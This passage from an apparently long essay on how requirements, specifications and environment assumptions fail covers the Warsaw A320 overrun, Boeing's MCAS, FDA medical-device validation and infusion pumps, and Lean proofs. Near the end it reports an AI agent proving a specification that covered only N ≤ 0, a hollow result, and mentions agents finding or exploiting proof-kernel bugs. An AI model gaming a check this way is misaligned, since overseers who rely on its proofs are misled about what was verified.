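| 15:34:19 | 2,800 m | 72 knots | Aircraft leaves the runway |
| 15:34:22 | 2,890 m | 58 knots | Aircraft hits the embankment |

The pilot had banked about three degrees to the right to counter a crosswind, so the right gear came down first and hard enough to compress its shock absorber. The left shock absorber did not compress, because the wings were still carrying too much of the weight, and every "on ground" condition needed both sides. Each shock absorber needed a load of 6,300 kg to register, so the wings had to shed at least 12,600 kg, about a fifth of the aircraft's 58.9 tonnes, before both could. Spoilers would have removed the lift at once, but they could not extend until the lift had already fallen. According to the Main Commission, the lift fell far enough only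 when the airspeed had dropped to 136 knots.

The wheel-speed condition could have released the spoilers sooner if the wheels had spun up quickly. But a tyre on a flooded runway can aquaplane, riding on a film of water without gripping. The Main Commission concluded that the aircraft aquaplaned during its landing roll, probably from the beginning, and that considerable wear on three of the four main tyres could have contributed. By its account, the wheels did not reach 72 knots until about four seconds after the left gear registered, when the aircraft was still moving at about 136 knots.

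### The assumption about the runway

Michael Jackson, who set out the relation S ∧ W ⊨ R with Pamela Zave, argues in *The meaning of requirements* (1997) that requirements concern the environment, whereas a machine can respond only to the events and states it shares with the environment. This distinction helps locate the fault. An avionics system's environment includes the pilot, the landing gear and the runway. Whether the aircraft is on the runway is a fact about the environment, and no sensor on the A320 measured it directly. The systems received signals about shock absorbers and wheels, and the designers had to assume how those signals related to a landing.

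Let *landed* mean that the aircraft is on the runway, and *enabled* that the spoilers will extend if the pilots have selected them. Let *signal* mean that both shock absorbers are compressed or both sets of wheels are turning faster than 72 knots. With ⇔ for "exactly when", the spoiler logic is:

R: enabled ⇔ landed

S: enabled ⇔ signal

W: signal ⇔ landed

R follows from S and W by substitution, but W contains two claims. The first is that the signal never occurs in the air (signal ⇒ landed), which protects against spoilers opening in flight. Nothing at Warsaw contradicted this claim. The second is that an aircraft on the runway always produces the signal (landed ⇒ signal), which assumes that the runway will either push back on both legs or spin both sets of wheels. At Warsaw, neither happened for nine seconds because the aircraft was moving fast and tilted on a film of water.

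The product met S throughout. The spoilers stayed down while the signal was absent and were fully extended two seconds after it appeared. The Main Commission found the aircraft serviceable. The spoilers would have passed further tests against S too, because S required them to stay down in these circumstances.

This analysis depends on what "landed" means. Jackson warns against everyday words that have no rule for recognising the thing they name, and gives the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as an example. An indicator that was supposed to show whether a valve was shut showed only whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved it, and the valve was open while the panel indicated that it was shut. Shock absorber compression is a similar stand-in for landing. The designers could reasonably have decided that an aircraft with one main gear on the runway and the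 other barely touching had not landed, since opening the spoilers on a bouncing aircraft might drop it hard. If "landed" means "firmly down on both main gears", W was true at Warsaw and the system satisfied R. The fault is then a requirement gap, because R no longer expresses the need to stop before the runway ends.

The Main Commission recommended that Airbus study a way to use spoilers and reversers in an emergency even when these criteria are not met. Such an override would replace the assumption about shock absorbers with an assumption that pilots know whether they have landed. At Warsaw, the jolt from the right gear gave the crew the false impression that both main gears had touched down.

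### The part played by the crew and the weather

The Main Commission attributed the accident mainly to incorrect decisions and actions by the crew after they learned of windshear, a sudden change of wind, on the approach. It said the braking design and gaps in the operations manual "also affected" what the crew did.

The tower had given the wind as 25 km/h from 160 degrees. On a runway with a heading of 113 degrees, that meant a headwind of about nine knots and a crosswind from the right. But a cold front was crossing the airport, and the tower's data did not yet show that the wind had shifted behind the aircraft. When the right gear touched, the tailwind was about 18 knots, above the limit of 10. The crew could have seen this on their wind display, or from a ground speed well above their airspeed. They talked about the changing wind but did not act on it. They had also switched off the weather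 radar once they could see the airport.

The crew flew faster than usual because of the windshear reports. Lufthansa's manual allowed up to 20 extra knots if the runway was long enough, but its landing tables had no correction for the extra speed. Airbus's own manual allowed 15 knots, and Airbus later warned against keeping the excess speed until touchdown. The aircraft passed 50 feet at 159 knots, although the recommended speed was 130. The pilot flying was completing a check after 90 days away from flying, and the Main Commission thought the instructor beside him had given him too much independence. It judged that abandoning the landing was justified and still feasible.

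The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much each factor mattered. The aircraft slowed at an average of about 1.9 m/s² between the left gear's touchdown and the end of the runway. At that rate, it would have needed about 1,990 metres to stop if braking had begun when the right gear touched down, and 2,030 metres were available. That margin is too small to say that immediate braking would have prevented the overrun, but the aircraft would have reached the end of the runway far more slowly. If it had touched down at the same point at 130 knots, with the permitted 10-knot tailwind, it would have needed only about 1,350 metres to stop.

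At 130 knots, both shock absorbers would probably have compressed almost at once, as they did at 136 knots in the accident. The assumption that a landed aircraft produces the signal was therefore much safer for landings within the normal limits. This made the limits on speed and tailwind part of W, as assumptions about what crews would do. Lufthansa's windshear procedure weakened those assumptions, because a crew that added 20 knots and touched down gently could land too fast for the shock absorbers to trigger the signal. The people who wrote the procedure would have needed to know about the spoiler logic to see this danger.

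### What MCAS was for, and how it grew

Boeing developed the 737 MAX from an earlier 737 by fitting larger engines, among other changes. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigation agency, the NTSB, explains that the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this tendency. This function in the flight control computer brings the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface on the tail.

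As first delivered, it worked as follows:

1. It became active when the autopilot was off, the flaps were fully retracted, and the angle of attack reported by either of the two sensors exceeded a threshold that depended on the aircraft's speed relative to sound.
2. It moved the stabiliser in the nose-down direction. Once the reported angle fell below the threshold, it moved the stabiliser back.
3. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement at any time with the electric trim switches on their control wheels.
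4. If they did so and the reported angle remained high, MCAS commanded another nose-down movement five seconds later.

MCAS was meant to give the aircraft acceptable handling. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team from NASA and ten aviation authorities, describes it as a way to change how the control column felt to the pilot. Boeing first needed MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres such as tightening turns, where the aircraft might otherwise have failed to meet the handling regulations. During flight testing, Boeing extended it to low speeds because the aircraft's behaviour near a stall was unacceptable without it.

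In a conclusion reproduced by AirInsight, the Indonesian final report on the first accident, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), states that Boeing expanded MCAS to low speeds during development and increased its limit to 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement. JATR's chairman, Christopher Hart, said MCAS had evolved from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system", and asked whether poor communication had kept people from considering the consequences.

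JATR found that Boeing had not updated some certification documents to reflect the changes. Separate groups at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, received information about MCAS in fragments, which made the system's implications hard to recognise. The description of MCAS was also removed from the draft manual for flight crews during certification. As a result, the FAA board responsible for assessing training needs was not fully aware of the function.

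The certification rules made it easier to overlook the angle-of-attack sensors. For a derivative aircraft, the process focused on what had changed and what the changes affected. Boeing had not altered the sensors, and MCAS did not affect them, so they fell outside that scope even though they affected MCAS. JATR therefore recommended adding "areas affecting a change" to the analysis. The sensors had been adequate in the older aircraft, but evidence from that use was no longer enough because their readings were now used to move the stabiliser.

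### The pilot in the safety assessment

Boeing had to consider what would happen if MCAS activated when it should not. Manufacturers classify such a failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, which determines how strict the safety requirements are. Boeing rated unintended MCAS operation in the normal flight envelope as "major", meaning it might reduce control capability or increase the crew's workload. After Boeing decided in March 2016 to revise MCAS for low speeds, pilots evaluated the hazard again in a motion simulator, and the rating stayed the same.

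The rating depended on the pilots' containing the failure. NTSB lists four assumptions that Boeing applied to flight control systems on all its models:

- Pilots readily recognise an uncommanded input and can counteract it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a specific procedure.
- Counteracting it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- The pilot acts immediately to reduce heavy control forces, by re-trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
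- Crews follow the emergency procedures that they have memorised in training.

If a nose-down movement continued, Boeing expected the crew to recognise a "runaway stabiliser" and follow the procedure for it. That procedure includes cutting electric power to the stabiliser trim with two switches and trimming by hand.

"Immediately" meant within four seconds. FAA guidance for test flights often allows one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to react, and JATR found that manufacturers seemed to use these four seconds as a design assumption about pilots in general. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would move the stabiliser only a little more than one degree before the pilot responded, which Boeing assumed would be manageable. MCAS would take just over nine seconds to reach its full 2.5 degrees.

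JATR looked for studies that supported the FAA's figures and found none. The three-second reaction time went back at least to guidance from 1968, when crews monitored their autopilots constantly. A NASA study of airline pilots had found substantially longer times, even for events the pilots expected. Manufacturers had to justify their assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than one second, so the usual assumption needed no evidence. Test pilots also know which malfunction is coming and how to respond, unlike airline crews on ordinary flights.

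The MCAS argument can also be written in terms of R, S and W. R is that a false activation must not cause the crew to lose control of the aircraft. S describes the four steps by which MCAS responds to a sensor and to the trim switches. W must include the assumption that whenever the sensor reading is wrong, the pilots will recognise the movement and correct it in time. The pilots are part of the environment, as the runway was at Warsaw, but their behaviour is less predictable.

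### What the simulator tests left out

Boeing did test how pilots would respond, using an engineering simulator. Its engineers moved the stabiliser as fast and for as long as MCAS would command, up to the function's maximum. The pilots saw the trim wheel turning, felt the column get heavier and had indications that the nose was dropping. Boeing told the NTSB that it aimed to study how pilots responded to the movement, regardless of its cause.

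However, the cause affects what else happens in the cockpit. A sensor that falsely reports a high angle of attack can also activate the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. It can also corrupt the airspeed and altitude readings on one side, triggering alerts that the two sides disagree. Boeing did not simulate a false sensor reading, so the pilots in these tests had a moving stabiliser without the other warnings. The safety assessment that NTSB reviewed did not include those warnings either. JATR adds that nobody had singled out MCAS for extra scrutiny of human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and that no human factors tests examined whether its design was adequate.

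The flight demonstration of out-of-trim handling was also milder than a full MCAS activation. It applied the ordinary trim rate of 0.2 degrees per second for three seconds, giving 0.6 degrees of nose-down movement, about a quarter of the MCAS limit.

### How three crews responded

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Its left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one throughout the flight. The stick shaker activated at take-off, and the speed and altitude readings disagreed. Once the flaps were up, the stabiliser moved nose-down for 10 seconds. The crew trimmed the nose back up, and about five seconds later the stabiliser moved nose-down again. They then extended the flaps, which stops MCAS from operating, and retracted them almost two minutes later. More than 20 further nose-down movements followed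 in six minutes. The crew used the trim switches to counter them but did not fully offset the last few.

On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same sensor error. After several nose-down movements, the captain cut off the electric trim. He restored it, the problem came back, and he cut it off again. The crew then trimmed by hand until they landed. Pilots could therefore contain the failure, but this crew needed several activations, and far longer than four seconds, to settle on the right action.

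On 7 November 2018, the FAA ordered a flight manual revision that described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and told pilots to cut off the electric trim and leave it off. The revision was meant to make W true by informing the pilots, and it left P and S unchanged.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. Its left sensor read about 59 degrees higher than the right. After two nose-down movements, the crew discussed the cutoff switches, and the recorded data are consistent with their using them. But the aircraft was still out of trim, and they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the electric trim was working again, which suggests someone had restored power. Five seconds after two short nose-up inputs, MCAS moved the stabiliser once more and the nose began to drop.

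According to JATR, cutting off the power may not have been enough, because a crew that does so before correcting the trim has to turn the stabiliser by hand, which takes more force at higher speeds and with larger trim errors. JATR also thought that closer FAA review would probably have identified that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the smaller tail surface that the control column moves. That possibility casts doubt on Boeing's conclusion that pilots could return the aircraft to level flight with the column alone.

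In both accidents MCAS acted on a high sensor reading, as its specification required. Unlike at Warsaw, there was a fault elsewhere in the aircraft, but airliner designers have to allow for failed sensors. After its own review, FAA (2022) listed as safety issues MCAS's use of a single sensor, its repeated commands and the extent of its authority over the stabiliser. All three are features of the specified design, so a perfect test campaign against S would have confirmed them.

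KNKT identified nine contributing factors and did not blame MCAS alone. According to *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019), it saw Boeing as the catalyst for a disaster that would not have happened without other factors. KNKT told the victims' families that MCAS had been approved on the basis of incorrect assumptions, according to The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019). NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt, quoted by Flight Safety Foundation, described a model gap when he spoke of "a gap between the assumptions used to certify the MAX" and what the crews experienced.

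### What ARP4754A asks for

Aviation already had a guideline meant to catch such errors. ARP4754A, published by the standards body SAE International in 2010 and since replaced by ARP4754B, covers the development of civil aircraft and their systems. In it, "validation" means requirements validation.

The guideline extends validation to assumptions. Developers should state each assumption, tell the teams that depend on it, and justify it with data. For MCAS, this would have meant recording the four-second response as an assumption, telling the people who were increasing the function's authority that their work relied on it, and producing evidence that airline pilots respond that quickly amid the warnings that a failed sensor sets off.

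The rigour of this work depends on the severity of the failure. Boeing rated the failure "major" on the assumption that pilots would respond quickly. According to KNKT, that rating meant that Boeing did not have to analyse the failure more rigorously. A more rigorous analysis might have exposed the assumption, which had not been tested.

While Boeing was developing the MAX, the FAA was sponsoring research into requirements errors. The final report appeared in December 2016, three months before the FAA certified the first model. DeSalvo and Fogarty (2016), in *Safety Issues and Shortcomings With Requirements Definition, Validation, and Verification Processes*, both of Boeing, reviewed airworthiness directives, service bulletins and safety databases, and examined eight real events in which requirements errors may have played a part. They also sent questionnaires to experts, first at Boeing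 and then across the industry. They grouped the root causes under four headings:

- incomplete, incorrect or missing requirements
- incorrect implementation of correct requirements
- inadequate analysis of the impact of changes
- incomplete or incorrect planning, both technical and managerial

Their recommendations included better analysis of how systems interact and better guidance on how single and multiple failures spread. They also concluded that ARP4754A could do more to address growing complexity and integration.

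The study does not show how common each cause is, because its authors chose the events and relied heavily on expert opinion from their own company. But they wrote it before either accident, so hindsight about MCAS could not have shaped the categories. Two of the weaknesses they identified, in how engineers analyse changes and how they analyse spreading failures, closely match what investigators later found. MCAS gained authority while parts of its safety assessment stayed the same, and one bad sensor reading set off several alarms and caused MCAS to move the stabiliser.

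### An inadequate guideline, or one that Boeing did not follow

JATR mostly supports the view that ARP4754A was sound and that Boeing fell short in applying it. Boeing had chosen to meet the guideline's objectives for the MAX, and the FAA had agreed to its methods. But the team found places where Boeing could meet those objectives "more robustly", and design assumptions that nobody had adequately reviewed, updated or validated. It called ARP4754A an example of current best practice and asked the FAA to ensure that manufacturers apply such practice. Jeffrey Guzzetti, a former head of accident investigation at the FAA, told the Los Angeles Times (*Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash*, 2019) that the Indonesian findings confirmed that Boeing had failed to ensure a safe design and that the FAA had failed to catch that failure. Flying's *FAA Critical of Boeing Safety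 Culture* reports that a later panel commissioned by the FAA criticised the company's attention to human factors before the crashes.

The opposing view is that Boeing followed the existing rules and the rules were inadequate. NTSB found the four assumptions about pilots consistent with FAA regulations and guidance, which gave manufacturers no clear direction on how to account for several alerts at once. The FAA and industry had already reported in a joint 2002 study that no methods existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. NTSB thought that better methods probably existed by 2019, but they were neither common nor compulsory. It recommended that the FAA develop tools for validating assumptions about pilots and then require their use. A guideline that tells engineers to validate an assumption helps little if nobody has agreed what counts as evidence. The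 FAA, the European regulator and Transport Canada had also reviewed development assurance on the MAX before JATR did, and JATR said it did not intend to invalidate their results.

Each view is more convincing for some of the assumptions than for others. The four-second response came from official guidance with no research behind it, and any manufacturer could have adopted it in good faith, so the regulators bear much of the responsibility for it. The simulator tests are harder to excuse. Boeing could have identified the need to include a stick shaker and conflicting airspeed readings by asking what could make MCAS activate by mistake and what else that fault would do, which required no new theory of human error. It also did not need a better guideline to update its safety documents when MCAS became more powerful, because ARP4754A already called for assumptions to be visible to the people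 who relied on them.

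## Medical devices: a law that requires both checks

ARP4754A was a guideline that Boeing chose to follow, but for US manufacturers of all but the simplest medical devices, verification and validation have been separate legal duties since the late 1990s. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates these devices, added design controls to its manufacturing rules in *Medical Devices; Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP) Final Rule; Quality System Regulation* (1996).

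### What the design-control rule required

The design controls formed section 820.30 of title 21 of the federal regulations. They covered devices in the FDA's two higher risk classes and a few in the lowest, including surgeons' gloves and any device automated with software. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Design controls* (2011) gives each check its own paragraph:

- Under (f), verification had to confirm that "the design output meets the design input requirements". The inputs are the written requirements for the device, and the outputs are the drawings, code and other documents that define it.
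- Under (g), validation had to ensure that "devices conform to defined user needs and intended uses". The manufacturer had to test the first production units, or their equivalents, in actual or simulated use.

A manufacturer that had flawless verification records but had never tested its device in use was therefore breaking the law. The FDA enforced the validation requirement. The violations cited in one of its warning letters included failure to validate a design under actual or simulated use conditions, according to Ofni Systems, a compliance vendor.

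Paragraph (c) came close to requiring manufacturers to validate their design requirements. They had to make sure that the requirements addressed the needs of the user and the patient, and they needed a way to deal with incomplete, ambiguous or conflicting requirements.

The regulation's definition of design validation was weaker than the requirement in paragraph (g). ComplianceOnline's *Medical Device Design Verification and Validation* quotes the definition as establishing that "device specifications conform with user needs and intended use(s)". A team could do that on paper by comparing the specifications with a list of needs, but paragraph (g) also required tests on production units.

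### What changed in February 2026

On 2 February 2026 the Quality Management System Regulation replaced this text, which had spelled out its requirements in full. NSF's *FDA QMSR* (2026) explains that the new rule adopts an international standard, ISO 13485:2016, as its core requirements and adds a few provisions of the FDA's own. Verification is now in clause 7.3.6 of that standard and validation in clause 7.3.7.

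The new rule still requires both checks. In its FAQ, *Quality Management System Regulation*, the FDA calls the standard's requirements, taken as a whole, "substantially similar" to the old ones. MedDeviceGuide describes the two checks under the new rule in almost the same terms as (f) and (g).

Inspections changed more, because FDA inspectors may now read a company's internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews, which the old rule exempted from inspection. An inspector can now see, for example, an internal auditor's complaint that a validation study was inadequate. An ISO 13485 certificate does not exempt a manufacturer from FDA inspection.

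The new regulation also incorporates clause 3 of ISO 9000:2015, which defines validation in terms of "requirements" for an intended use, where the old rule referred to user needs. A manufacturer could misread those requirements as S, which was harder to do with the old wording. That reading is hard to defend, though, because the FDA has said that the old and new duties are substantially similar.

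### The record of infusion pumps

An infusion pump delivers drugs or nutrients into a patient's body at a programmed rate. US hospitals and other healthcare settings had over two million infusion pumps in 2006, according to a market estimate in the FDA's *White Paper* (2010), which launched an initiative to make the pumps safer. From 2005 through 2009, the agency received about 56,000 reports of adverse events associated with pumps, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. Fourteen were Class I, for devices with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. Another 70 were Class II, where any harm is likely to be reversible or the chance of serious harm is remote.

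Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Launches Initiative to Reduce Infusion Pump Risks* (2010) puts the deaths among these reports at more than 500. *A review of human factors and infusion pumps* gives 710, a figure from a summit that the FDA co-hosted in 2010. Both figures count reported deaths associated with pumps, whether or not the pumps caused them.

The FDA concluded that many of the problems came from design and engineering, and its examples include failures of both kinds. Some pumps had "key bounce", in which one press of the zero key occasionally registered as two, so a nurse who typed 10 might get 100. That violates any sensible specification, and enough verification testing can find it. Other pumps did not make clear whether to enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms. If a nurse enters 154 for a patient who weighs 154 pounds, and the pump expects kilograms, it will calculate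 a weight-based dose 2.2 times too large even though its arithmetic is correct.

### The first number on the screen

The best documented case of the second kind is the Lifecare 4100 PCA Plus II, a pump that Abbott Laboratories introduced in 1988. Patients press a button to give themselves a dose of pain medicine, often morphine, within limits that a nurse sets (patient-controlled analgesia, or PCA). The nurse also enters the drug's concentration, which the pump uses to convert milligrams into millilitres.

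*Point-Counterpoint on PCA Pump Safety* (Vicente, 2000) criticised that step. Vicente, a human factors researcher at the University of Toronto, had studied the pump for eight years. Hospitals could replace the factory setting with either of two other configurations. In one of these, the screen initially showed a concentration of 0.1 mg/ml, which the nurse could accept or change with arrow keys. Morphine commonly came at 1 or 5 mg/ml.

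Let *D* be the prescribed dose, *e* the concentration entered and *t* the true concentration in the syringe. The pump delivers a volume of *D*/*e*, so the patient receives *D* × *t*/*e*. If the prescribed dose is 1 mg and the nurse accepts a concentration of 0.1 mg/ml, the patient receives 10 mg from a 1 mg/ml syringe and 50 mg from a 5 mg/ml syringe. The pump would still record 1 mg, and any limit in milligrams would be wrong by the same factor.

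Several patients died while connected to the pump, and investigators at two safety organisations linked the deaths to programming errors. Neither Vicente nor his critics claimed that the pump had malfunctioned. If S was to deliver *D*/*e*, the pump met it. The problem was in W, which had to include the assumption that *e* equals *t*, meaning that the nurse had compared the number on the screen with the syringe. Vicente quotes a defence of the design in which accepting a value was "an active decision" that made staff look at the concentration. He replied that pressing a button does not prove what a person has looked at or thought, and Boeing's assumptions about pilots had the same weakness.

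Hypothetical tests of this pump show how differently the two checks treat that step.

| | Verification test | Validation test |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | A technician with a written procedure | Nurses with ordinary training |
| Task | Enter 0.1, 1 and 5 mg/ml in turn, request 1 mg each time and measure the liquid | Read a prescription, load a 5 mg/ml syringe and program the pump while colleagues interrupt |
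| Standard | 10, 1 and 0.2 ml, within tolerance | The patient would receive the prescribed dose |
| Result | Pass | Fail if any nurse accepts 0.1 mg/ml, which would give 50 times the dose |

The technician might also confirm that 0.1 mg/ml appears first, as specified, and record a pass even though that order is the hazard. Repeating the test would not reveal the hazard, because the technician takes the concentration from the procedure and never has to read it from a syringe.

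In *Human Factors Consultant Rebuts PCA Pump Danger Charges*, a reply written at Abbott's request, Andre (2000) disputed the diagnosis, arguing that nurses had more likely entered the wrong digits than accepted the initial value. A high initial value would not stop someone from choosing 0.5 instead of 5.0. The factory configuration offered morphine at 1 mg/ml first and 5 mg/ml second, so nurses who used the stronger solution had learned to decline the first option and accept the second. Andre warned that if Abbott swapped the two, habit would lead those nurses to choose the wrong one, and a rare error could become common.

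In *Patients Perceived Still at Risk with PCA Pumps* (2000), Vicente replied that he had not proposed a quick fix and that he and his colleagues had not run a clinical trial of an alternative interface. He also noted that Andre had been a paid consultant to Abbott. Andre's point about habit is still a good one, and a validation test can settle it. Nurses who know the old pump and nurses who don't would each program both versions, and observers would see where the wrong numbers came from. Paragraph (i) of the later rule required manufacturers to validate design changes, or verify them where appropriate, before introducing them.

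Abbott decided to remove the step. *Abbott Addresses Medication Errors Through Advanced PCA Technology* (McLeskey, 2000) announced a successor that would read the drug and its concentration from a bar code on Abbott's prefilled syringes. W would then depend on the bar code matching the contents instead of on a nurse reading a label.

### Testing with the people who will use the device

The Lifecare 4100 was on sale for eight years before the FDA issued its design-control rule, so its history cannot show what the rule would have caught. That depends on how manufacturers carry out validation. In its non-binding guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), the FDA recommends testing the final interface design under realistic conditions with participants who represent the intended users. It also recommends testing every critical task, meaning any task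 in which a mistake or omission could cause serious harm.

Much of the advice is about making the test match real use. If nurses will work in dim light with several alarms sounding, the test room should have dim light and alarms. Participants should receive the same training as real users, then wait an hour or even several days before the test, because people forget what they learn. The manual should be available if it would be on the ward, but nobody should tell participants to read it. Testers may not ask participants to think aloud, since nurses don't do so at work. The manufacturer's employees may not take part unless they are the only users, as with some service equipment. The test should also use production units, because a prototype with a brighter screen or softer keys might pass where the pump on sale would fail.

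Testers record errors and "close calls", in which a participant makes a mistake but corrects it in time. They then interview all the participants. In one of the FDA's invented examples, three participants start to purge an infusion line while it is still connected to the patient. Two others avoid the mistake but say the same screen confused them, and all five suggest improvements.

A simulation is sometimes too artificial. Results from testing a home dialysis machine in a conference room may not hold in a patient's home, so the FDA recommends testing such devices in actual use after a simulated test has shown that they are reasonably safe. Clinical trials can supply some of this evidence, but their participants usually have different training and closer supervision than ordinary users.

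A manufacturer that finds serious errors needs new data showing that its remedy works. Promising the FDA more training or a clearer label is not enough, and the manufacturer cannot leave a fixable flaw for the next version of the device.

### How much fifteen participants can find

The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. Nurses and patients who run a pump at home count as two groups, so a test of the pump should include at least 30 people. The agency reissued the guidance in August 2026. Research Collective, a human factors consultancy, lists the changes as updated definitions, a revised section on documentation and the removal of an appendix. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) describes the core expectations for validation testing as unchanged. Neither source mentions a new minimum, so the recommendation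 of 15 per group apparently still stands.

If a problem affects a share *p* of users, the probability that it appears at least once among *n* participants drawn independently and at random from the user population is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Share of users affected | Chance of appearing among 15 | Participants needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96% | 14 |
| 10% | 79% | 29 |
| 1% | 14% | 299 |
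| 0.1% | 1.5% | 2,995 |

Fifteen people are therefore enough to find common problems but will usually miss rare ones. A problem that affects 18% of users has a 5% chance of affecting none of the 15.

To support its minimum of 15 participants, the FDA cites a 2003 experiment by Faulkner with 60 users of a piece of software. Samples of 15 found 97% of the known problems on average and never less than 90%. The known problems were only those seen among the 60 users, and a problem that affects 1% of users has a 55% chance of not appearing in a group that size. The FDA also warns that formulas for this kind of calculation assume every participant has the same fixed chance of encountering a problem, and that "none of these assumptions reflects the real world". It presents 15 as a practical minimum for finding flaws and understanding their causes, not for measuring how often they occur.

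Good testers can learn more from the same 15 people by having each one repeat the task. If nurses enter the wrong concentration once in 1,000 attempts, having each person program the pump ten times instead of once raises the chance of seeing the error from 1.5% to about 14%, provided that the attempts are independent. Watching for close calls and interviewing participants helps more. If a screen causes an error in 1% of users but confuses 10%, testers have a 79% chance of finding some sign of trouble, as long as they notice hesitation and ask about it.

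None of this would reliably catch the rarest errors. McLeskey wrote that more than 22 million patients had used Abbott's pump safely. An error that affected one patient in 100,000 would affect 220 out of 22 million, but a test in which 15 participants each programmed the pump once would have only about a 0.015% chance of revealing it. Andre's strongest point in the pump's favour, that nurses program it correctly nearly every time, also implies that the pump might well have passed a test with 15 nurses.

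### Paperwork and late discovery

A rule that requires signed and dated results can lead companies to treat validation as paperwork, and the 87 recalls are some evidence that this happened. They came roughly a decade after the FDA made validation compulsory, and the agency admitted in 2010 that dealing with pump failures case by case had not been adequate.

But the recalls are poor evidence about validation alone. The problems the FDA described included broken housings, failed batteries and faulty software, which verification ought to find. Some pumps in use were also older than the rule. The agency's remedies covered both checks. It offered to analyse manufacturers' code for programming errors, and its draft guidance recommended validation where people would use the pump, such as a hospital or a home. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) announced final guidance on the human factors information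 that manufacturers should submit for review before sale. A reviewer who reads the test results then can spot validation done only as a formality sooner than an inspector who reads the file years later.

Final tests can still reveal faults. In *A Summative Usability Evaluation of an Infusion Pump Through Simulation-Based Testing*, nurses completed every operational task within three minutes and generally found the pump easy to use, but the researchers also recorded near-misses, failures and flaws in the interface. An evaluation based only on the nurses' opinions would have been favourable.

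The complaint about timing is harder to answer, because production units exist only at the end of development. The FDA's solution is for teams to test mock-ups and prototypes with users before then. If a team skips this and the final test exposes a design flaw, the agency says that test "essentially becomes a formative evaluation", its term for these earlier trials. The team then has to change the design and test again.

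Surveillance after sale has to find the problems that small tests miss, and it does so badly. Vicente cited studies in which only about 5% of medical incidents were reported. In *How Infusion Device Interface Design Contributes to Adverse Events*, Nemeth, Conran and colleagues found that the FDA's database contained many pump events but little insight into why they happened. Broader error counts are also hard to interpret. One study in the review of human factors found errors in 60% of infusions, but these included expired drugs and incomplete labels, which a better keypad would not prevent. In its later *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative*, the FDA reports that it carried out the actions it had planned, but this does not show how many injuries those actions prevented.

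A medical device with a known problem can stay in use for years. Abbott began designing the Lifecare 4100's successor in 1996 and planned to release it in 2001. According to Vicente, nearly 4,000 US hospitals were still using the old pump in December 2000, and Abbott had not recalled it.

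## Machine-checked proofs: what remains when verification is complete

Tests check only some cases, whereas a machine-checked proof establishes P ⊨ S for every case that S covers, provided that a few trusted components are sound. This closes the evaluation gap, but S may still be the wrong statement and W may still be false.

### How a proof covers every case

Take a program that adds up the whole numbers from N down to 1. It starts with a total of 0 and a counter at N, then repeatedly adds the counter to the total and lowers the counter by one, until the counter reaches zero. S requires a final total of N(N + 1)/2. A tester can try N = 10 and get 55, but that leaves every other N untested. Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, use such a loop to show how a proof covers them all. The proof establishes a broader claim, that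 from any total *t* and any counter *m* ≥ 0, the loop ends with a total of *t* + *m*(*m* + 1)/2:

1. If *m* is 0, the loop stops at once with the total *t*, as the formula predicts.
2. Otherwise, one pass changes the total to *t* + *m* and the counter to *m* − 1. If the claim holds for *m* − 1, the final total is (*t* + *m*) + (*m* − 1)*m*/2, which equals *t* + *m*(*m* + 1)/2.
3. So the claim holds for 0, hence for 1, hence for 2, and so on without end. Setting *t* = 0 and *m* = N gives S.

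A proof assistant is software for writing and checking proofs. Lean, the proof assistant behind most of the recent AI-written mathematics, turns a proof into a chain of elementary logical steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each step. In *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms. Because the kernel checks every step, it doesn't matter whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof.

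People still have to trust the definitions a proof uses. The proof above treats numbers as unlimited in size. On a machine that stores the total in a signed 32-bit number, which can't exceed 2,147,483,647, the program would go wrong at N = 65,536. The proof would still be valid, but it would not apply to that machine. Zhai and colleagues made a similar mistake in their formal definition of Python, which at first gave 1 as the remainder of 7 divided by −3, whereas Python gives −2.

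The kernel is also a program and can have bugs. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, De Moura (2026), who created Lean, points to two postmortems on kernel bugs from August of that year and notes how good AI agents have become at finding them. De Moura now distributes four additional kernels with Lean, so that users can recheck a proof with programs that are unlikely to share a bug. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved that it cannot accept a proof of a false statement. That proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and the official Lean kernel checked it, so users still have to trust both. Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) not having seen any AI agent exploit a kernel bug unless somebody explicitly told it to.

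A proof about a program's source code also assumes that the compiler and the runtime work correctly. The compiler turns the program into machine instructions, and the runtime is the code that supports the program while it runs.

Better kernels and compilers cannot show that S is the right statement. In one of Zhai and colleagues' experiments, an AI agent had to write its own specification for an addition loop and then prove it. In two of the three set-ups, the agent's proof was valid but almost worthless, because the claim it proved covered only N ≤ 0 and left out every positive number.

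### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

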